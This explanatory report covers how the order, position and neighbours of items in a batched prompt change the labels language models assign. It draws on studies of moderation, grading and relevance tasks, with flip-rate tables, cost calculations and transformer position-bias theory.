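# How item order changes the labels language models give in batches, and what shuffling fixes

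## What is batched labelling, and what does it mean for it to depend on order?

Batched labelling means putting many texts into one prompt and asking a language model to label each one. The texts may be comments awaiting moderation, tweets in a research corpus or students' answers to a test question. Batching uses fewer tokens than labelling each text separately, because the instructions go into the prompt only once. It relies on the assumption, which few users state, that a text would get the same label anywhere else in the list, and in any other list.

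*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives a case where the assumption fails. A school science question asked how an organism's optimum condition relates to its range of tolerance. The reference answer places the optimum within the range, and one student wrote, "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance." A human grader marked this correct. Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download, also graded it correct, with a probability of 0.97, when the prompt held no other answer. The researchers then placed the answer in random batches with 24 others. The model graded it partially correct as item 14 of one batch (with a probability that rounds to 1.00) and as item 15 of another (0.85), but correct as item 8 of a third (1.00).

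The answer never changed, and the prompt included an instruction to grade each answer on its own. The difference in grades was not just random variation, since the grade stayed "correct" for the answer alone and "partial" in the first batch when Xie and Alanwar renamed the item keys. Rewording the instruction in that batch made no difference either. The three batches differed in which 24 answers shared the prompt, the order of those answers, and the position of this one, so the example cannot show which of these changed the grade. It is also a single answer, so the next section looks at how often such changes happen.

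### Tokens, prompts and a sample batch

Language models process text in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as words, parts of words and punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts an English token at about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. The text a user supplies in a request is the prompt, and its tokens are called input tokens. The tokens the model generates in reply are called output tokens. Providers charge for both, often at different rates.

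These models are autoregressive, which means they write one token at a time, and each new token depends on the prompt and everything the model has written so far. Modular's *Autoregression*, a glossary entry from a software company, describes this as a model using its own output as input. When a model labels the twelfth item in a batch of 25, its input consists of the instructions, all 25 items and the eleven labels it has already written. When the prompt contains a single item, the input is only the instructions and that item.

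A small batched prompt might look like this:

```
Rate each comment for harm.
0 = harmless, 1 = rude, 2 = abusive
Reply with a JSON object that gives one digit per comment.

1: Great goal, shame about the referee.
2: Nobody asked you, clown.
3: Is the match on again tonight?
4: People like you should stay off the pitch.
```

JSON is a plain-text format of names and values that a program can read reliably. A reply to this prompt could be `{"1": 0, "2": 2, "3": 0, "4": 1}`. The numbers let the program match each label to its comment, and they also help the model keep track. But they mark positions in the list, so if someone reorders the comments and renumbers them, the clown remark may become comment 4.

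Some batched prompts ask the model to list only certain items instead of labelling every one. Anthropic's guide *Content moderation* recommends putting several messages in one prompt when moderation need not happen in real time. Its sample prompt asks only for a list of the messages that violate the rules, so any message not listed is treated as acceptable. This format may be less accurate. In *Evaluating LLMs with Multiple Problems at once*, Wang, Kodner and Rambow (2025) compared seven models on both kinds of request. When they asked which of the listed texts belonged to a class, one class at a time, accuracy was on average 32 points lower than when they asked for a label on each text. When they asked for all the classes in one prompt, it was 12 points lower. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better, but asking for a label on every item is the more careful choice,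 and this report covers prompts that do so.

The word "batch" also has two other meanings in this field. It can mean a group of unrelated requests that a server runs together on a graphics processor to use the hardware efficiently. It can also mean a discounted bulk service for requests that can wait. Anthropic's *Batch processing* advertises 50 percent off and describes a service that handles each request independently. Someone who sends 10,000 single-item prompts through it is still doing single-item labelling, because the model labels each text with no others in view. From here on, a batch is the set of items that share a prompt.

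### Why people batch

The saving comes from the instructions. Suppose that they take S tokens, including any definitions and worked examples, and that each item takes L tokens. A single-item prompt then costs S + L input tokens. A prompt with k items costs S + kL, and dividing by k gives the cost per item:

S/k + L

Suppose the instructions take 1,500 tokens, each item takes 100, and a batch holds 25 items. A single-item prompt then takes 1,600 tokens, while the batched prompt takes 4,000, or 160 per item, a tenth as many. With the bulk discount alone, the single-item prompt's 1,600 tokens at half price would cost as much as 800 at full price, still five times the batched figure.

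How much money batching saves depends on the model and the volume. Anthropic lists input prices of $0.10 per million tokens for Claude Haiku 5.5 and $5.00 for Claude Opus 5. For 100,000 items of the size just given, batching lowers the input bill from $800 to $80 on Opus, but only from $16 to $1.60 on Haiku. For a platform with a billion posts a month, it lowers the monthly bill from $160,000 to $16,000 even on Haiku.

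The savings level off as batches grow. In the same example, the input falls to 400 tokens per item with five items per prompt, 250 with ten, 160 with 25, and 115 with 100. It can't fall below 100, the length of the item itself. A batch of 25 already captures 96 percent of the possible saving, so much larger batches save little more money. The proportional saving is also smaller for long items. With items of 1,000 tokens and the same instructions, a batch of 25 cuts the input per item by a little more than half, from 2,500 tokens to 1,060. The formula leaves out output tokens, since every item needs its label either way. It also leaves out the discounts that providers now give on repeated instructions, which change the comparison and are discussed with the remedies.

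According to Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, nearly all published social science that labels texts with language models still sends one text and one question per prompt. Coding 100,000 texts on four variables takes 400,000 requests that way. With 25 texts per prompt and all four variables asked together, it takes 4,000, and token costs fall by more than 80 percent. Batching as defined here cuts the number of requests by a factor of 25, and the remaining factor of four comes from asking for all four labels at once.

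### How large a batch?

Cheng, Kasai and Yu (2023) proposed and named the method in *Batch Prompting*. They tested it mainly with Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, on ten datasets of commonsense questions, arithmetic problems and language-understanding tasks. Each prompt contained twelve worked examples, which took up most of its length. They grouped these examples into batches too, to show the model the format it should follow, and numbered the questions and answers so that each answer could be matched to its question.

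With six questions per prompt, costs fell to as little as a fifth. Accuracy held up reasonably well, ranging from 3 points above single-question prompting to 4 points below, depending on the dataset. These figures make the method look somewhat better than it is, because they come from the best-performing batch size for each dataset. When Cheng and colleagues varied the batch size on five datasets, accuracy usually declined as batches grew, and at six it dropped markedly on four of the five. They advised staying below six. The decline was worse with longer inputs. On questions about tables, accuracy fell most steeply with batch size when the prompt included rows of the table as well as its column names.

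In a side experiment, Cheng and colleagues filled each batch with either similar questions or deliberately varied ones. Neither method consistently beat random grouping, and both scored about 4 points lower on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that mistakes in early answers were spreading to later ones. The experiment only hints that answers in a batch can affect one another.

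The advice on batch size is out of date. Wang and colleagues put up to 100 short texts in a prompt, without worked examples, and found an average accuracy of 72.3 percent, compared with 75.5 percent for one text at a time. Pipal and colleagues tested eight more recent models on tweets that experts had coded. Six of the models had an accuracy at 100 tweets per prompt within 2 points of their accuracy on single tweets, but two small OpenAI models broke down at 250 tweets and above. Anthropic still warns that larger batches might slightly lower quality, and leaves users to find a suitable size by experiment.

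These results all measure accuracy, the share of labels that match a human's or an answer key. They don't show whether an item keeps its label when the batch around it changes.

### Slot, order, membership

Suppose the four comments in the sample prompt are A, B, C and D, from a dataset of eight, A to H. Labelling the whole dataset four at a time requires dividing it into two batches, say A–D and E–H. Such a division is called a *partition*. Another partition might put A, C, E and G in one batch and the rest in the other.

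In comment C, someone asks whether the match is on again. The comment's *slot* is its position in the batch. The other three comments are its *neighbours*. Its *membership* is the set of neighbours, whatever sequence they come in, and the *order* is that sequence. The table lists several prompts in which C could appear.

| Comments in the prompt | Slot of C | Neighbours of C, in order | Changed for C since the top row |
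|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 3 | A, B, D | – |
| D, A, C, B | 3 | D, A, B | order |
| C, A, B, D | 1 | A, B, D | slot |
| E, H, C, F | 3 | E, H, F | membership, and the order with it |
| G, C, E, A | 2 | G, E, A | slot, membership and order |

Xie and Alanwar call the combination of slot, membership and order an item's context. Let Y(i, c) be the label that item i gets in context c. Labelling is *separable* when Y(i, c) = Y(i, c′) for every item i and every pair of contexts c and c′, which means that an item's label does not depend on its slot or its neighbours. Separable labels are consistent, but they can still be useless, as they would be if a model rated every comment harmless.

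In many applications the label matters only because it determines a *decision*, a yes or no at some threshold. For example, a moderator might remove every comment rated 2. The *flip rate* between two conditions is the share of items whose decision differs between them. Suppose the order A, B, C, D gives the four comments the labels 0, 2, 0 and 1, as in the sample reply, and after a reshuffle the same comments get 1, 1, 0 and 2. Three labels have changed. A's change from 0 to 1 doesn't affect the decision, but the moderator now removes D instead of B. The number of comments removed is still one, but two of the four decisions have changed, so the flip rate is 50 percent.

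The two conditions may be two orders of one batch, two partitions of a dataset, or a batch and single-item labelling. The choice affects how to interpret the results, because each comparison changes different things. Reordering a batch keeps the same items in it, whereas a new random partition redraws all three parts of an item's context.

The same distinction separates two kinds of *shuffling*. Shuffling the whole dataset before splitting it into batches gives every item random neighbours as well as a random slot. Shuffling within each batch randomises only slot and order, so it keeps any grouping in the original file. If the comments were sorted by topic, C still shares its prompt with comments on its own topic. *Permutation voting* repeats the within-batch shuffle several times, labels the batch in each order, and keeps each item's most frequent label. Four items have 24 possible orders,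 but 25 items have about 1.5 × 10²⁵, so both research and practice have to rely on samples of orders.

### Two order effects that are easy to confuse with this one

Language models also react to the order of other parts of a prompt, such as the labelled examples and the answer options within a question. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, put the same four examples in all 24 orders and saw accuracy on a sentiment task range from near chance to above 85 percent. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, found that reordering examples shifts accuracy almost as much as replacing them. For answer options, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, measured gaps of 13 to 75 points between the best and worst orders. Both effects can occur when the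 prompt contains only one item to label.

In the multiple-choice literature, "flip rate" has a different meaning. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, rotate the options of each question through every starting position and count the question as flipped if the chosen answer differs in any rotation. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, they report a flip rate of 22.5 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. A question with four options is answered four times, which gives it more chances to flip than an item labelled in only two batches, so the two kinds of flip rate are not directly comparable.

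## How many labels change when the same items are batched differently?

The most direct way to test the effect of order is to keep the same items in a batch and change only their sequence. Xie and Alanwar did this with batches of 25. On two tasks, rating comments for harm and grading students' short answers, random reordering changed 10.2 to 20.6 percent of decisions, depending on the task and the model. The average was 13.6 percent, or three to four decisions per batch. On a third task, predicting a review's star rating, reordering changed only 2.7 to 4.0 percent.

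### Tasks, models and baselines

Each task had 2,000 items. The harm task used comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter and a scale from 0, for ordinary chat, to 4, for dangers such as credible threats. A comment counted as harmful from level 2, which covers insults and harassment aimed at a person. In the grading task, the models decided whether school science answers were fully correct, using the collection that includes the answer about the range of tolerance. In the star task, they decided whether Yelp reviewers had given four stars or more.

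Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-E4B, Granite-3.3-8B and GLM-4-9B each labelled every item. All five are small open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 4 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token. The same prompt should therefore give the same labels every time, apart from the effects of rounding differences when a graphics processor handles several prompts together.

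Almost any change to a prompt can change some labels, so a flip rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. Xie and Alanwar measured three baselines on batches whose items and order stayed the same. They renamed the item keys (m0 instead of c0), reworded the instruction, and ran the same prompts one at a time to measure the effect of rounding alone. The table shows the range of flip rates across the five models for each change, in percent.

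| What changed | Harm | Grading | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding only | 0.9–2.1 | 0.5–1.5 | 0.1–0.4 |
| Names of the item keys | 3.5–5.9 | 1.6–6.0 | 0.4–1.0 |
| Wording of the instruction | 4.4–6.5 | 4.2–8.4 | 1.3–2.2 |
| Order of the whole batch | 12.1–17.5 | 10.2–20.6 | 2.7–4.0 |
| New random partition | 13.0–17.4 | 10.8–21.9 | 3.1–4.0 |
| Batch of 25 instead of the item alone | 13.7–19.7 | 10.7–19.7 | 4.7–5.7 |

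On harm and grading, reordering the items changed about two to three times as many decisions as the larger of the two wording changes did for the same model. Numerical rounding explains very little of this effect, since running the prompts on a different type of graphics processor changed at most 2.8 percent of decisions and hardly affected the flip rate between partitions.

On the harm and grading tasks, randomly dividing the items into new batches, which changes their neighbours as well as their order, changed 11 to 22 percent of decisions, compared with 4 to 8 percent for the largest baseline. The gap was 6.5 to 13.3 points, and the 95 percent confidence intervals all had lower bounds of at least 5.3 points. Averaged over the five models and both tasks, new batches changed 14.8 percent of decisions. Reordering alone changed more than nine-tenths as many, so the new neighbours added little.

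On the stars task, the gap over the largest baseline was only 1.4 to 2.0 points. Before the runs, Xie and Alanwar had decided to call the effect general only if at least three models showed a gap whose confidence interval stayed above 2 points on both grading and stars, the tasks they had added to the harm task. All five models did so on grading but none did on stars, so the claim covers only tasks that leave real room for judgement.

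With the reworded instruction, a new partition still changed 9.9 to 21.0 percent of the five models' decisions on harm and grading. Labelling items one at a time is steadier, but rewording the single-item prompt changed 3.1 to 8.3 percent of decisions on the same tasks.

A flip rate is an average over items that may behave very differently. Let pᵢ be the probability that item i gets a yes in a random batch. Two independent partitions then disagree about it with probability

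2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

and the expected flip rate is the mean of this quantity over all items. It is zero for an item that always gets the same decision and reaches one half for an item whose decision is a coin toss. A flip rate of 15 percent could therefore come from 30 percent of items being coin tosses while the rest never move, or from a larger group that moves less often. When Xie and Alanwar looked at each item's decisions in six different batches, they found at least one yes and one no for 24.5 to 49.9 percent of items on harm and grading. The average is about a third, which is far more than a handful of borderline cases, though most items kept one decision throughout.

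### Separating order, slot and membership

Reordering a whole batch moves an item to a new slot and also rearranges its neighbours. To separate these effects, Xie and Alanwar built two further conditions from each partition. In the first, five items per batch kept their slots (the 1st, 7th, 13th, 19th and 25th) while the other 20 changed places. In the second, every item kept its slot but moved to a batch where all 24 neighbours were new. Replacing the neighbours also changes their order, so the second condition changes both.

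For a yes-or-no decision, half the flip rate between two conditions equals the variance that the redrawn factors contribute. This variance can be split into additive parts due to order (O), slot (S), membership (M) and the interaction of slot and membership (I). The interaction is the effect of having these particular neighbours at this particular slot, beyond the average effects of the slot and the neighbours separately. It changes whenever the slot or the membership changes. The table shows which parts each condition contains, with average flip rates for the five models on harm and grading.

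| Condition | Redrawn | Parts | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep slot, reorder the others | order | O | 10.8% |
| Reorder the whole batch | order, slot | O + S + I | 13.6% |
| Keep slot, new neighbours | order, membership | O + M + I | 13.1% |
| New random partition | all three | O + S + M + I | 14.8% |

The last two rows differ only in S, so the slot accounts for 14.8 − 13.1 = 1.7 points. The second and fourth rows differ only in M, so membership accounts for 14.8 − 13.6 = 1.2 points. Order accounts for the 10.8 points in the first row, and the interaction accounts for the remaining 1.1. By this count, the order of the neighbours produces nearly three-quarters of the flips, though that share includes a small contribution from rounding, which varies anew in every condition.

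The figure of 10.8 percent includes a correction for the first slot, where labels were much steadier. When the rest of the batch moved, 4.0 percent of decisions changed in the first slot, against 9.9 to 11.8 percent in the other four. The first slot was one of the five held fixed but is only one of 25 in a real batch, so Xie and Alanwar reduced its weight accordingly. As a check, they looked at items that happened to land in their old slot when the whole batch was reordered, and 11.0 percent of those decisions changed.

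Counting flips has a drawback, which is that they don't grow in proportion to the size of a disturbance. Xie and Alanwar therefore also estimate the shares on a modelled scale. They assume that each item has a hidden score in each context and gets a yes when the score passes a threshold. The scores in two contexts follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, which can be estimated from how often the decisions agree. The disturbance is 1 − ρ, the share of the scores' variance that the change of context accounts for. If half of all decisions are yes, the flip rate is

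arccos(ρ)/π

A 1 percent disturbance to the scores flips 4.5 percent of decisions, and a 10 percent disturbance flips 14.4 percent, only about three times as many. The first disturbance therefore causes most of the flips, and later ones add fewer. Since every condition redraws the order, counting flips exaggerates the effect of order relative to other disturbances.

| Part | Share of flips, mean | Share on the modelled scale, mean | Range on the modelled scale |
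|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the neighbours | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.42 to 0.69 |
| Slot | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.09 to 0.32 |
| Membership | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.01 to 0.25 |
| Slot and membership combined | 0.07 | 0.07 | −0.07 to 0.18 |

The ranges cover the ten combinations of model and task. True shares can't be negative, so the negative values are estimation error. Individual estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval excluded zero in nine of the ten combinations for the slot, six for membership, and none for the interaction. Stars are missing because too few decisions changed to divide into shares.

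The modelled shares also depend on the assumption that context disturbs every item's score by the same amount. The model predicted the share of items with mixed decisions across six batches to within 0.4 points on average. With fifteen batches, it underestimated the share by 1.8 points, which suggests that context affects some items more than others.

The effect of membership is the most open to dispute. Xie and Alanwar decided in advance that evidence for it would require the share due to new neighbours, with the slot fixed, to be clearly above zero on at least two tasks for at least three models. Their chosen formula gave a share of 0.22 to 0.44, and every model passed on both harm and grading. But that formula gave the steady first slot a fifth of the weight, which made order look weaker and membership stronger. With the correct weights, the share fell to 0.10 to 0.30 and only one model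 passed. Adding the items that had kept their slots by chance raised the number to three, the minimum required, and Xie and Alanwar call the result borderline. A follow-up in which the models labelled every batch in nine orders gives firmer support. The share for membership alone was 0.11 to 0.22, and it was clearly above zero in all ten combinations.

The slot number itself also appears to be a minor factor in document search. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) had models grade how relevant passages are to a query, with 20 passages per prompt, and tracked how each passage's score varied when the passages were shuffled. For Qwen3-4B, the slot and the prompt a passage fell into explained less than a fifth of that variation on average. The rest is consistent with an effect of the surrounding passages, but the analysis doesn't separate the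 effect of which passages those were from the effect of their order.

### The same question for relevance labels

Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking*, divided the variation differently. They used BRIGHT, a collection of search queries that take some reasoning to answer. For each query, they put one document known to be relevant in 30 batches and recorded each time whether the model judged it relevant. The model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B they had trained to write out its reasoning before answering. It sampled its tokens with some randomness, so its answers could vary even when the prompt didn't.

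Huang and colleagues repeated the test in three ways. First, they kept all 30 batches identical to measure the randomness of sampling. Next, they kept the same documents but changed their order, including the position of the relevant one. Finally, they also changed the documents batched with the relevant one. They report variances, and doubling these gives the approximate chance that two runs disagree, by the formula 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) above.

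| What varied | Disagreement, batches of 2 | Disagreement, batches of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling only | 12.6% | 12.4% |
| Sampling and order | 15.2% | 20.6% |
| Sampling, order and neighbours | 16.6% | 22.6% |

With ten documents in a batch, shuffling added about 8 points of disagreement, and changing the other documents in the batch added another 2. The proportions are close to those of Xie and Alanwar, although the model, task and type of decoding all differ. Both results also show that a label can vary a good deal for reasons unrelated to batching. Here, sampling alone accounts for more than half of the disagreement. Anyone who compared two orders without accounting for this variation would attribute all of the disagreement to order.

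The experiment is a limited test of batched labelling. Huang and colleagues describe their split of the variance as a heuristic because its sources are not fully independent. They followed only one document per query, and the model output a list of relevant documents instead of a label for each one.

A passage's relevance may also depend, for good reason, on the other passages in its batch. The paper's example is a query about the role of sea otters in kelp forests. A passage saying that unchecked sea urchins destroy kelp looks relevant beside one saying that otters eat urchins, but much less relevant without it. A student's answer, by contrast, should get the same grade whoever else took the test.

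### Ambiguity and the choice of threshold

The items in the star task were easy. All five models matched the reviewers' actual ratings closely and were undecided on few reviews. A new partition still changed the written rating for 16 to 21 percent of reviews, but about four-fifths of these changes were between neighbouring ratings on the same side of the threshold, such as from four stars to five, so the decision stayed the same. The ratings are therefore less stable than the decisions, which matters to anyone who analyses the ratings themselves, for example by averaging them. On harm and grading, where more items lie near the threshold, a new partition changed 19 to 39 percent of the written labels.

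The choice of threshold matters for the same reason. When the label is whether a review gave five stars, the flip rate between partitions rises to between 5.5 and 6.8 percent. When only the most dangerous level counts as harmful, the rate falls below 3 percent for four of the five models, mainly because they put so few comments at that level. Such a low rate is weak evidence that the labels are stable, since a rare label can change often among the few items that receive it and still barely affect the overall rate.

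A model's probabilities don't reliably identify the unstable items. Xie and Alanwar classed an item as unsure if the model gave a yes a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 when labelling it alone. On harm and grading, unsure items flipped between two partitions 14 to 38 percent of the time, and the others flipped 6 to 21 percent of the time. The share of unsure items ranged from 2.4 to 47.8 percent depending on the model and task, so for some models this test would flag almost no items. It would not have flagged the science answer about the range of tolerance, whose grade changed in two of its three batches.

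### Batch size

Smaller batches use many more input tokens per item for only a modest gain in stability. Xie and Alanwar split one of their partitions into batches of different sizes and compared each decision with the one made when the item was alone in the prompt. On harm and grading, 9 to 16 percent of decisions differed with five items per prompt, and 12 to 23 percent differed with 50. In the earlier cost example, a batch of five uses two and a half times as many input tokens per item as a batch of 25.

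These figures measure how much batched labels differ from single-item labels. Part of that difference could be a consistent shift that all batches share, so the figures don't measure how often two different batches of five disagree with each other. The relevance experiment offers more direct evidence. Shuffling added 2.6 points of disagreement in batches of two and 8.2 points in batches of ten, while the amount added by new neighbours rose only from 1.4 to 2.0 points. This suggests that the effect of order grows with batch size, at least between two and ten items.

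### Model size

Xie and Alanwar repeated the harm and grading tasks with four models of 14 to 32 billion parameters. A new partition changed 5.9 to 14.6 percent of these models' decisions, or about one in ten on average, compared with one in seven for the smaller models. The table shows flip rates in percent between the same two partitions, with the largest baseline in brackets.

| Model | Harm | Grading |
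|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3 (4.6) | 12.9 (4.7) |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5 (6.2) | 11.7 (4.6) |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.0 (3.8) | 9.1 (2.8) |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.6 (5.5) | 10.3 (4.7) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13.0 (4.4) | 10.7 (4.2) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.4 (2.6) | 5.9 (1.8) |
| GLM-4-9B | 16.2 (6.5) | 15.6 (8.0) |
| GLM-4-32B | 11.1 (3.2) | 10.6 (4.3) |

The larger Gemma and GLM models had about a third to a half fewer flips than the smaller ones. Their baselines fell by a larger proportion, so batching became more disruptive relative to a change of wording. The Qwen3 models don't improve steadily with size, and the 32-billion-parameter model flips more often than the 14-billion-parameter model on both tasks. The larger models also ran on different hardware, and Gemma-4-31B used a different chat template and output format. With only two sizes each for Gemma and GLM, the comparison can't establish a trend.

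An earlier run on 2,000 randomly chosen comments adds two smaller Qwen3 models. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, returned only 674 of the 6,000 valid labels required. With 1.7 billion parameters, renaming the key of a single item changed 24.2 percent of decisions and batching changed 24.0 percent, so this model is too erratic for batching to matter much. The figures were 3.2 and 12.9 percent with 4 billion parameters, and 1.1 and 12.8 percent with 8 billion. Between those two sizes, the effect of renaming a key fell by two-thirds while the effect of batching barely changed. A model whose labels are stable under trivial changes to the prompt can therefore still be sensitive to the other items in the batch.

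### Commercial and reasoning models

As of early December 2026, no published test appears to have reordered the same batch for a current frontier model and counted how many individual labels changed. Nor does one appear to exist for large reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The broadest test of production models, by Pipal and colleagues, measured accuracy under one fixed shuffle, so it could not detect labels that flip between orders. Only a few related results are available.

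In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026) asked two models to decide from titles and abstracts which of 6,642 papers belonged in five software-engineering reviews. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Going from one paper per prompt to batches of 20 changed an average of 5.7 percent of GPT-5-mini's decisions and 16.0 percent of Llama's. Depending on the review, the share ranged from 1.3 to 14.0 percent for GPT-5-mini and from 5.6 to 26.7 percent for Llama.

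Hida and colleagues also added a sentence to the prompt giving the share of papers that belonged in the review. When papers were batched, this sentence changed none of Llama's decisions, so random variation is unlikely to explain the much larger effect of batching on that model. It changed 0.9 to 9.3 percent of GPT-5-mini's decisions, so a fair part of the batching effect on that model may come from ordinary sensitivity to the prompt or variation between runs. The study used only one arrangement of the batches, so we can't tell from its figures how much of the change comes from order.

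The closest test on a leading model comes from Frohmann and colleagues, who included OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. The model graded 100 candidate passages per query in five prompts of 20, and a threshold on the grades determined which were kept. The researchers shuffled all 100 candidates before dividing them up, so each shuffle changed the passages' positions, their order and which ones shared a prompt, all at once. Across ten shuffles, the sets of passages kept had an average overlap of 0.707, meaning that about 71 percent of the passages kept in at least one of two shuffles were kept in both. GPT-5.4 was considerably more stable than the smaller Qwen3-4B, which had an overlap of 0.439 without special training.

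The overlap measure leaves out passages that both shuffles rejected, so an overlap of 0.707 does not mean a flip rate of 29 percent. If each shuffle keeps 20 of the 100 candidates, for example, an overlap of 0.707 means that about 17 passages are in both sets and about seven are in only one, which is a flip rate of roughly 7 percent. The true figure depends on how many passages meet the threshold.

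Some of the difference is also noise, since GPT-5.4 doesn't always return the same grades for the same prompt. When Frohmann and colleagues repeated prompts exactly for three queries, 96.3 percent of grades agreed. Their index of how much two rankings disagree, which runs from 0 for identical rankings to 0.5 for unrelated ones, was 0.023 between exact repeats and 0.118 between shuffles. Noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain the changes, but three queries are too few to estimate its contribution with much confidence.

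Xie and Alanwar first noticed the effect in a commercial moderation system for Chinese video comments that uses a closed model, Jev 1.13. On two public test sets, rating comments in batches of 16 instead of one at a time changed 9.2 and 10.7 percent of decisions. Rerunning the same batches changed 1.7 and 1.5 percent of decisions. Grouping the comments by topic instead of taking them in file order changed 6.7 and 8.7 percent, slightly more than rewording the rating instructions did. Jev 1.13 returns a probability for each comment instead of writing all its labels in one reply. The underlying data are not public.

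The relevance experiment comes closest to directly testing how order affects reasoning models. Its model wrote out its reasoning before every answer, and shuffling ten documents still raised the disagreement between runs from about 12 to 21 percent. But that model has only 7 billion parameters, and a much stronger one might use its reasoning to consider each item separately.

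## Why can a label depend on position and neighbours?

A language model that labels 25 items in one reply produces the labels in turn. Let x stand for the whole prompt, with its instructions and all 25 texts, and let y₁ to y₂₅ be the labels. The probability of a full set of labels is a product with one factor per label:

P(y₁, …, y₂₅ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y₂₅ | x, y₁, …, y₂₄)

The twelfth factor, P(y₁₂ | x, y₁, …, y₁₁), should depend only on the instructions and the twelfth text, but nothing in the model's design keeps the other 24 texts and the eleven earlier labels from affecting it. Telling the model to grade each answer on its own only adds more text to x. Neighbours can therefore influence a label through their texts and through the labels the model has already given them. Xie and Alanwar call these routes the text channel and the verdict channel.

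The dependence arises because the model computes every factor from a single text containing everything so far. The equation is the chain rule of probability, so it holds for any set of labels. If the model treated the items independently, each factor would reduce to P(yₜ | instructions, text t) and the product would still be correct.

When a model labels a batch of 25 items in order, the texts of all the other items can affect the twelfth label. The labels of items 1 to 11 can affect it too, because the model has already produced them. A change to the third text may therefore change the third label, which may then change the twelfth. Reordering a batch changes both the texts' positions and the earlier labels, so comparing whole batches can't separate their effects.

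### How order enters the computation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token's internal representation with a weighted average of information from other tokens. The weights depend on the tokens' content. A weighted average doesn't depend on the order of its inputs, so information about order comes mainly from the causal mask and the position encodings.

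The causal mask allows each token to draw only on itself and earlier tokens. When a model encodes the first comment in a batch, it has processed only the instructions. By the twelfth, it has also processed eleven other comments. The same comment therefore has a different internal representation in slot 12 than in slot 1, and in slot 12 that representation depends on which comments precede it and in what order. Later comments can't change the representation, but they can affect the label, because the labels come after the whole list and each can draw on all 25 comments.

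Position encodings add information about distance. In rotary encoding, a common method, the attention score between a token at position i and an earlier token at position j is

qᵢᵀ R(i − j) kⱼ

Here q and k are vectors that the model computes from the two tokens' representations, and R is a rotation that depends only on the distance between the tokens. Moving the tokens further apart changes the score even if both vectors stay the same. ALiBi, a simpler method, subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance.

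The distance between an item's text and its label varies a great deal within a batch. Suppose a batch has 25 items of 100 tokens each, and each label takes five tokens, counting its key and punctuation. The first label comes about 2,400 tokens after the first item's text, because the other 24 items lie between them. The last label comes only about 120 tokens after the last item's text, because only the other labels lie between them.

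### Why the causal mask favours early text

Consider three tokens, each of which gives equal weight to itself and every token before it. After one layer, the third token draws a third of its information from each of the three. In the second layer it averages the three again, but half of the second token's information and a third of its own now come from the first token. The first token's share therefore rises to (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, or 61 percent, while the second's falls to 28 percent and the third's to 11 percent. After another layer, the first token's share is 79 percent.

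Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove a general version of this for networks made only of attention layers with bounded weights. As layers accumulate, the first token's share approaches 100 percent whatever the text contains, and the share of every other token shrinks exponentially. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) gives an exact formula for the case of equal weights. With H layers, the influence of a point a fraction x of the way through the prompt is proportional to

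(ln(1/x))ᴴ⁻¹ / (H − 1)!

With one layer, every position in the prompt has the same influence. With two, the first tenth of the prompt has a third of all the influence, and with three it has about 60 percent. This tilt towards early text appears without any training, so it comes from the architecture.

Working models don't ignore everything after the first token. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute much of the difference to residual connections, which carry each token's existing representation forward and add the result of attention to it. They describe a layer as

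(1 − λ)I + λA

where A is the attention average, I leaves every token as it was, and λ is the weight on attention. A small λ keeps information where it is, which favours the most recent tokens when the model predicts the next one. Position encodings that prefer nearby tokens push in the same direction. Combined with the mask, these forces usually give a U-shaped profile, in which the beginning and end of a prompt have more influence than the middle.

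Herasimchyk and colleagues compared this account with the measured influence of input tokens in 30 combinations of model and dataset. The average distance between the predicted and measured profiles was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the theory without residual connections. Their profile also fits the "lost in the middle" weakness, in which models use information in the middle of long inputs less well.

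Uneven influence can produce both slot effects and order effects. If comments near the start of a list have more influence, swapping the second comment with the tenth changes how much each of them affects the twelfth label, even though the twelfth comment hasn't moved. This would help explain why the order of the neighbours matters so much more than an item's slot number. But the theory describes average influence over many inputs and doesn't predict how many labels will change, or which ones.

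Experiments confirm that location alone can change an answer. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) moved an unchanged block of five worked examples around the prompt. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, moving the block from the start of the user's message to the start of the system prompt changed more than 20 percent of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's predictions. The same move changed fewer than 10 percent for the 70-billion-parameter version. Larger models generally changed fewer predictions, though not on every task.

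### Editing one reply at a time

Xie and Alanwar edited replies partway through to separate the two routes. In both the harm and grading tasks, they placed each of 200 target items among 24 random neighbours, once in slot 13 and once in slot 25. They let the model write its reply, cut the reply off just before the target's label, changed part of what came before, and recomputed the probability of each possible label. The replacement texts and labels came from a second batch with different neighbours.

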